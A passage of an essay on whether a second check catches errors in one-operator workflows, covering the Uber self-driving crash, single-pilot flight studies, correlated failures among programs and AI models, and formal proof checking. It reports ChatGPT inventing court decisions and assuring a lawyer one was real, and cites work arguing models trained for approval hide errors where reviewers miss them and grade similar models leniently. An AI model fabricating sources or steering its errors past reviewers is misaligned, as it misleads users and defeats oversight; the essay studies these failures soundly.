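This reasoning treats the second person as a note-taker. The NTSB points out that a second operator could also spot a hazard, and that having one in the car reminded the driver of their responsibilities. The tablet did neither, and it gave the driver a new reason to look away from the road occasionally.

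### The last six seconds

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car was travelling at about 45 mph when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
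| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
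| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because it trained operators to watch for them.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake hard. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so the software delayed braking for one second when avoiding a collision required hard braking. During that second, it checked the hazard without warning the operator, who had a chance to take over. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to make the impact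 less severe.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance, but they suggest that Uber had disabled a useful check.

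That left the operator as the only effective protection for a pedestrian the software had misclassified. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. In the last three minutes or so, she looked down 23 times.

The driver told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she had not used it for the last 19 minutes. The note-taking that Uber had added to her job therefore cannot have distracted her then.

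About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, more than four times as long as in the fatal lapse. Nothing happened, and probably nobody would have known about it without the later crash, because an operator's inattention goes unnoticed until it coincides with a machine failure.

Uber could have found out sooner, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

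### Would a second operator have prevented the death?

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had taken away a layer of protection, but it did not conclude that a second operator would have saved the woman's life, which its evidence could not establish.

A passenger might have seen the woman and shouted. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from her, and an attentive driver would normally have seen her from there. The NTSB calculated that the driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. That limit looks too strict, because the calculation appears to subtract the whole time needed to stop, as if the car stayed at full speed while braking. From 44 mph, the car needed roughly 70 feet to stop on that road, so the driver could have started braking about 2.6 seconds after the curve. If the passenger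 took one second to notice the woman and shout, the driver would have had about a second and a half to look up, understand the situation and brake. That might have been just enough, and even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

This assumes that the passenger was watching the road. Under the old arrangement the passenger was also working on a laptop, much as Skitka's co-pilots were working on multiplication problems. Both people would have ridden the same route many times without incident, which could have made them less watchful.

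A second person could also have helped much earlier in the trip, by making it awkward for the driver to keep looking at a phone. Few people would stream a television show for 40 minutes beside a colleague, particularly at a company that could dismiss them for it and encouraged staff to report each other. A second operator seems more likely to have prevented the death this way than by spotting the pedestrian.

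Uber's records can't be used to test the idea, because the NTSB does not give separate figures for the months with two operators per car and the months with one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, a period that includes both, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The true number of violations was probably higher, because supervisors checked so few recordings.

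The crash record also does not show how often one operator fails compared with two. Uber's test cars were involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. One death in about five months with single operators, after none with two, is far too little evidence to show a difference in risk. The investigation can, however, establish in detail how this check failed.

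### The operator as probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber's removal of the second operator appears in the detailed findings but not in the statement of probable cause.

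Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but calls this conclusion astonishing. The NTSB itself had described long lapses of attention as a typical result of watching reliable automation. Green argues that no one could have stayed attentive through the 73 circuits of the same monotonous road that this operator had completed. In his view, the cause lies with those who had the best opportunity to prevent the death. Uber had ample time and money to design a safer test, whereas the operator had a few seconds. He also puts much of the responsibility on the pedestrian, who could have waited for the car to pass.

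Green suggests that the NTSB was following a tradition in accident investigation, in which the "probable cause" is the event closest to the accident and anything earlier is a contributing factor. In a one-operator workflow, the operator is by design the last check before the work takes effect, so the last event before almost any failure will be the operator's miss. An investigator who followed this rule would name that miss as the probable cause nearly every time, whether the operator had been careless or the task had been impossible.

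He goes too far in treating the lapse as inevitable. Attention can drift involuntarily, but the NTSB regarded the operator's long look at the phone as deliberate, and the company's training had covered its phone ban. Green reports that the operator has said she was using a messaging app for work. That would make the lapse easier to excuse, but she would still have been looking away from the road.

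However, Uber should have expected that some operators would sometimes look away, because it had 254 of them in Tempe alone and had already caught others looking at their phones. In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash predictable and avoidable. He found Uber complacent too, saying it had dropped the second person partly because testing was going so well. One can hold the operator responsible for her conduct and still conclude that the workflow was badly designed.

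### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. The person in the passenger seat still took notes but now also had to monitor the road and the driving system. This went further than Pennsylvania's guidance, which called for a second person only on roads with speed limits above 25 mph.

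Uber's new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. This resembles the individual feedback that helped Cymek's pairs. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

Uber also changed the software. It no longer delayed emergency braking, it braked hard even when it could only soften an impact, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian.

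The NTSB said that the second operator and the new camera system began to address the weaknesses in Uber's oversight. But Uber made all these changes together and cut its cars' top speed by almost half, so even a perfect record afterwards could not have shown how much the second operator contributed.

### One pilot at the controls of an airliner

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a similar reduction for long flights. European rules require two pilots on airliners. Under the proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so airlines would need fewer pilots per flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

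*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the study's results. The researchers reviewed earlier literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two experiments in realistic flight simulators. They then compared what two pilots do now with what a lone pilot would have to do in 25 situations that can arise in flight, including a fuel leak, a fire and a change of route. In the simulators, the other pilot was out of the cockpit for 150 minutes at a time.

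Pilots are already alone in the cockpit while a colleague uses the toilet or takes a permitted nap of up to 45 minutes. Under the proposal, these periods would be much longer and a planned part of the flight.

### When the lone pilot is ill or asleep

If a pilot faints or becomes confused, a colleague in the next seat will usually notice. In a 1971 experiment with simulated cases of subtle incapacitation, noticing took 90 seconds on average, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect the same range of problems as reliably. A member of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might arrive too late or miss a subtle problem, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

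The clearest evidence of what a second pilot can do comes from American records for 1980 to 1989. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights. These led to 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. In the 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time.

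The comparison is imperfect because charter aircraft differ from airliners in many ways, and accident records may omit cases where a lone pilot felt ill but landed safely. Still, a second pilot is the obvious explanation for the safe recoveries in all 51 cases.

This result provides little evidence about checking an AI model's work, though. A co-pilot who takes over from an unconscious captain is a replacement, and does not need to notice anything the captain overlooked. An aircraft also has to keep flying, whereas an analyst's illness only delays the client reports. A firm that wants a second person to catch the analyst's mistakes needs evidence about cross-checking.

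Milder problems are harder to count. The 4,161 pilots who answered a survey's questions about subtle incapacitation reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness. The figure also leaves out cases that colleagues missed, so the true rate could be higher.

Being alone may itself make a pilot less alert. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and those flying alone reported being bored throughout, although their workload was comfortable. Few pilots took part, and the experiment relied on self-reports.

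The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup at first, because grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper would have as little as 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. In less urgent situations, the woken pilot was supposed to wait before taking part in decisions, but most participants found this hard to do. Crews also said they had difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest period.

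### When nobody cross-checks the pilot

Airline pilots routinely check each other's actions and decisions. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that would fully replace this for a pilot flying alone. Aircraft systems might cross-check some predictable tasks, but the pilot would have to check their own work on the rest.

In one simulator case, a pilot dealing alone with a passenger's medical emergency made a mistake in choosing an airport for an early landing. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back to the cockpit and the two worked through the decision together, using a standard method. The returning pilot had taken no part in the original choice, which may have made the mistake easier to see.

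Rutten and colleagues use this single example to show that a lone pilot's decisions are vulnerable. The example supports that point, but it cannot show how many wrong decisions a second pilot would have prevented, and they give no rate for such errors with one pilot or with two.

The second simulator experiment gave a more reassuring result, but it tested recently reunited crews rather than a pilot acting alone. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period with one pilot on duty. When they had, the resting pilot had woken up and returned to the cockpit before the fire started.

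### What the agency concluded

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that one pilot would be less safe. The study did not estimate how many more accidents there would be. Manufacturers withheld details of the systems they intend to build to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well these would work. The conclusion partly reflects this lack of evidence and could change if cockpits improve.

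It still matters who has to supply the evidence. EASA accepted the conclusion, using current cockpit designs as the reference, and said that any further study of the idea's feasibility would have to wait for new technology and more research. Its rulemaking would focus on advanced cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots, and its 2025 safety plan reflects this. Any later proposal to fly with one pilot would depend on data from those flights.

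EASA wants the second pilot's replacement to be shown to work while that pilot is still there to correct its failures. Uber removed its second operator first, once the tablet could do the visible part of the job, and found out what else it had lost only after someone had died.

A firm considering having its analyst work alone could copy that approach at little cost. For a few months, a colleague could keep checking the analyst's finished reports, and the firm could record every error that only the colleague found. The count would be a minimum for the errors the analyst missed, since the colleague might miss some of them too, but the firm would have it before ending the second check.

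### Court filings that cite cases that do not exist

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. Language models sometimes invent decisions, with plausible names and quotations. The lawyer who files a document is supposed to have checked its citations.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2023, a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a response, and it produced several decisions that did not exist. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and got the reply that it was. He could not practise in that court, so a colleague signed the response. The colleague read it for style and obvious mistakes but did not look up the cases.

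Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the decisions. The judge could not find them either and ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies. The lawyers filed texts, but ChatGPT had written those too. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Although the workflow nominally had two operators before the filing reached the court, the colleague trusted the first lawyer's research, much as the Sydney nurses often relied on what a colleague had told them. The first lawyer had asked the model whether its own output was correct. People working for the other side found the errors. They had a strong reason to look for weaknesses and searched for the cases themselves.

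The opposing lawyer caught the invented decisions before the judge relied on them, which limited the harm. Most one-operator workflows have nobody in that role. The analyst's clients may read the reports, but nobody pays an expert to search them for mistakes.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions, which shows that many people have filed documents without checking the citations. The count does not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations they removed before filing.

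Like an operator's log of corrections, the database also cannot show how many errors nobody noticed. 500 known cases imply about 56 unknown ones if opponents and judges catch 90% of the affected filings, and 4,500 if they catch 10%.

The known cases probably also give a misleading picture of the kinds of error that get through. An invented decision is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing. If a model cites a real decision but misstates what the court held, someone has to read the decision to notice. Errors may also survive more often when the other side has no lawyer or does not contest the point. To estimate how many errors remain, researchers would have to check a random sample of filings, including those nobody questioned.

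## Tests of software and proof checkers as the second check

Few organisations would pay an opposing lawyer to search every document for mistakes, but a second AI model costs very little, so it is tempting to add one as the missing check in a one-operator workflow. How much it helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first model and the operator. Engineers have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, when they hoped to correct mistakes in individual programs by running several separately written versions and taking the majority answer.

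Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same requirements without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

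Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. The published statistics imply that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teachers cannot be the whole explanation.

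About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its results. Others missed one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a line. One program with this mistake failed on 231 tests, including all 37 that another program with the mistake failed.

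Knight and Leveson did not blame the requirements for any of the shared faults. They suggested, among other things, that ordinary testing removes the faults peculiar to one program and leaves the shared misunderstandings behind. If so, the errors that survive a first check are the ones a second checker is most likely to share.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment that gave the same task to AI agents. The researchers ran 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, and asked each for one program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if their failures were independent.

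Ron and colleagues then worked out what would happen if three programs voted, for every possible group of three.

| Failures in a million tests | Single programs | Votes among three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

They regard this as strong evidence that voting is useful. The fall in the mean is less impressive than it looks, because one program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Leaving that program out would have cut the mean to about 173 without any voting.

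The published counts also imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. A program picked at random had a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18. A random group of three had a 31% chance of including at least two of them, and the majority vote was then wrong on all 419 tests. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures unique to one program but only slightly reduced those that many programs shared.

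The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points. That circle can be much bigger than the smallest one that contains them, especially when the points are almost in a line.

None of the programs written with Codex failed any of the million tests, so anyone who had known to choose Codex would not have needed a vote. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar across 224 programming problems and twelve models. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. With five programs voting, the share of fully correct results rose from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would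 have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. The best pair of models reached 97% by voting, but the strongest model alone reached 98%.

Using different programming languages or prompts helped much less than using different models. Even programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they ignored how the input was arranged on a grid. Nogueira and colleagues excluded very easy and very hard problems, which affects the percentages, and they did not test the largest models. Each problem was clearly specified and had one correct behaviour, whereas a client report is vaguer, which gives separate models more room to misunderstand it in the same way.

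### Whether better models share more mistakes

Accurate models often agree, so agreement alone is poor evidence of shared mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this chance agreement and took into account whether two models chose the same wrong answer. They compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

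They also found that models grade similar models leniently. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. A firm that uses one model to check another should therefore be cautious about high marks.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in programming, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Weaker models tended to share simple errors, such as methods too slow to finish in time, that the strongest models avoided. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it isn't clear that similarity always grows with ability.

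Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to pick the better of two answers, and each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

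n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the three models provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The measure describes how much information their agreement carries, not how accurate they are. A vote among the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more diverse group of eleven models equivalent to 3.8 independent judges.

The true overlap may be smaller, because the answer key can also be wrong. Suppose a key has mistakes on 40 of 1,000 two-option questions, and two models are each independently wrong on 4% of questions. Each model appears to be wrong about 77 times, and both appear to be wrong on the same question about 38 times. If the apparent errors were independent, that number would be about 6. In nearly all of the apparent shared errors, both models were right and the key was wrong.

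Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect on the correlation between ten smaller models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of the questions, so a few bad labels would hardly matter. For very accurate models, bad labels can account for a large part of the apparent errors, which might also explain some of the trend that Goel and colleagues found. The software experiments are more convincing on this point because the researchers could run each program and had reference solutions that had been carefully tested.

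A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

A person may add more variety than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and it cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between people. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

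Models may still tend to make the errors that people miss. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI systems that do safety research, argues that training a model to win human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. In the covariance formula, this means the model would make most of its errors where the operator's miss rate is highest. The paper does not measure how large the effect is.

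### Errors corrected and errors introduced

Instead of holding a vote, a firm could ask a second model to revise the draft. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates two effects of such a revision. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that the revision makes right, and the corruption rate, γ, is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. If a is the share that was right to begin with, revision improves the total only if

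c > γ × a / (1 − a)

The earlier condition for when an operator helps also applies to a model in the operator's place. The correction rate has to be more than 3 times the corruption rate if 75% of drafts are right, and more than 19 times if 95% are right.

Reitich tested two models on 500 arithmetic problems. Each model first solved the problems alone, then solved them again after seeing the other's worked solutions.

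| Model | Right alone | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after seeing the other's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 419 | 32 | 114 | 337 |
| Mistral | 173 | 263 | 10 | 426 |

The weaker model did much better with the stronger one's input, but the stronger one did worse. Neither was told to look for errors in the other's work, so a model asked to review might do better. The rates also depend on the task and the prompt, so a firm would have to measure them for its own workflow.

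A change in overall accuracy doesn't show how often revision corrects wrong answers or how often it spoils right ones. Reitich reanalysed an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. It could have spoiled 8 answers and corrected none, or spoiled 17 and corrected all 9 of its errors. In another version, the procedure used the known answers to stop GPT-4 from revising anything that was already right, and the score rose to 195. Revision is much safer with a reliable way to tell which answers are wrong.

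*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to self-correct. If that is right, the correction rate falls as a model improves, while the required rate rises.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting with much better results in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure.

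They gave each move to a fresh run of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system kept asking for the next move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins by a lead of k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

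With an error rate of one in 1,000, a system without voting would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. If an answer needs a lead of three to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, and the chance of any mistake over the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The real system finished without an error.

All the votes came from one model, the arrangement that performed worst in the programming study. It worked here because a second attempt usually did not repeat the first one's errors. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. They also discarded very long or badly formatted answers, because these often came from confused reasoning that made several attempts get the same move wrong.

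Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If the model were right only 40% of the time on some move and otherwise always made the same mistake, voting until one move led by three votes would select the wrong move 77% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would raise that percentage.

The small steps help because each has one correct answer, so a program can compare the answers exactly, and the vote removes an error before the next step builds on it. If each vote covered 1,000 moves, only about 37% of the answers would be entirely right at the same error rate, and the system would need far more attempts to find a winner. An analyst's firm could split a report into steps such as reading a balance, finding a date and calculating a return, but choosing a suitable index doesn't have one correct answer.

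The researchers also supplied the strategy. If it had been wrong, every voter would have followed it, and the system could have made a million wrong moves without any disagreement. That would be a specification error, which more votes on the same instruction cannot remove.

### When the model is right and the operator is wrong

A second model could check the operator's work as well as another model's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers at first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, which turned out to contain the mistakes.

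This is direct evidence that a model can correct an expert. The problems were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have copied the answers, and its disagreement with the expert gave people a reason to look again. But if the model had made the same mistake as the expert, its answer would have been marked right and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it.

When a person and a model disagree, always accepting the person's answer could keep more errors than it prevents. Suppose experts are wrong on 5 of 50 problems and the model is wrong on 1 other. They then disagree on six problems, and the model is right on five of them. Always accepting the experts' answers would keep all five of their errors.

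In the analyst's workflow, a model could calculate each return from the account records after the analyst has finished editing, without seeing the analyst's version. It would only flag differences, so it could catch a false correction without introducing one. Someone would still have to settle the disagreements. If the analyst does this, the firm should record which warnings the analyst rejects and have a colleague recheck some of them, because the radiologists in the screening trials were too ready to dismiss an AI's correct warnings.

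The physics problems were well defined, and a second calculation helps most with problems of that kind. A second calculation that starts from the same wrong instruction would only repeat the specification error.

Differences between models' results can expose an unclear request. In the missile experiment, two ways of measuring an angle both fitted the requirements but gave different results in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues noticed the ambiguity because some programs' results differed from the reference program's. An operator could try a simpler version of this method by giving several models a new instruction and reading the cases where their results differ. This would not reveal a misunderstanding that all the models share, or an instruction that is clear but wrong.

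### What a proof checker checks

The strongest machine check applies fixed rules instead of relying on another model's opinion. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, basic assumptions called axioms, and results already proved, whereas a proof on paper may state that a step is obvious. A comparatively small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

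The kernel's verdict does not depend on how convincing an argument sounds or who wrote it. The kernel is no more likely to accept a false step because a model found that step plausible, so it comes very close to meeting the definition of an independent check. It also makes no false corrections, since it accepts or rejects a proof without editing it. Ghanem argues more generally that formal proofs can restore independence between a builder and a checker, but only for the kinds of fault the proofs cover.

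Lean's most famous test came in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a report by the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

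Alpöge had guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In a workflow with one operator, the human check would normally fail at that point. Here Lean could check every step, so the proof did not depend on Alpöge being able to follow them all.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also ran. His checks confirmed the proof, its extension to a wider family of functions, and a version of only 76,000 lines that had appeared on 25 November.

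Repeating the check is worthwhile because the kernel is a program and could have a bug. An AI that tries enough arguments might find one by accident. Separately written checkers reduce this risk, although Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the checkers' bugs may be related. The check also needs to cover what a proof assumes. Lean lets an author add axioms or leave a placeholder where a proof is missing, and it can list every axiom and placeholder a theorem depends on.

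### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can check that a proof proves its formal statement, but not whether that statement is what people mean by the Riemann hypothesis. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is one half.

A small change to the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could make it a different theorem. For example, mathematicians have known a short proof of the similar claim that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part greater than 1 for well over a century. Lean would accept that proof, but it wouldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Definitions matter just as much. Division by zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Mathlib sets the result to zero for convenience, so a careless formula can be true in Lean for a reason its author never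 intended.

People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is far less work than reading the proof, and many people can do it independently. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was especially easy to check because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before the proof, and Mathlib already contained a formal version to compare with the theorem Claude had proved.

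A company that wants to check its own work this way usually has to write the formal statement itself. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how the French firm CLEARSY is attempting this with railway signalling data. Claude drafts rules in a mathematical language, a solver program tests the track data against them, and engineers compare each rule with the written standard.

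One rule requires transmitters in the same group on the track to be at least 5 metres apart. The solver measures distance in centimetres, so the rule uses 500. If Claude had written 50, the solver would have accepted transmitters half a metre apart, and its calculation would have been correct. Only someone who compared the rule with the standard would have found the mistake.

The engineers have 82 rules to review and can reuse them on every new line, whereas the data grow with each kilometre of track. This makes careful review by several people more practical. But if only one engineer confirms the rules, that engineer is again a single point of failure, and a mistake could affect every line. The method can also handle only 43 of the 147 requirements that CLEARSY took from the standard, so the rules leave the rest unchecked. The review is still under way, and Lecomte and Germain do not report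 how often people miss a wrong rule.

CLEARSY also runs its rules on a set of track data with deliberate faults. A rule that accepts a known fault must be wrong, so this tests the rules instead of the operator. The analyst's firm could likewise test a rule for choosing an index on a few invented clients for whom the right choice is clear. A colleague should choose those clients and write down the right answers before seeing the rule. If the analyst did this, a mistaken belief about bonds would end up in both the rule and the test.
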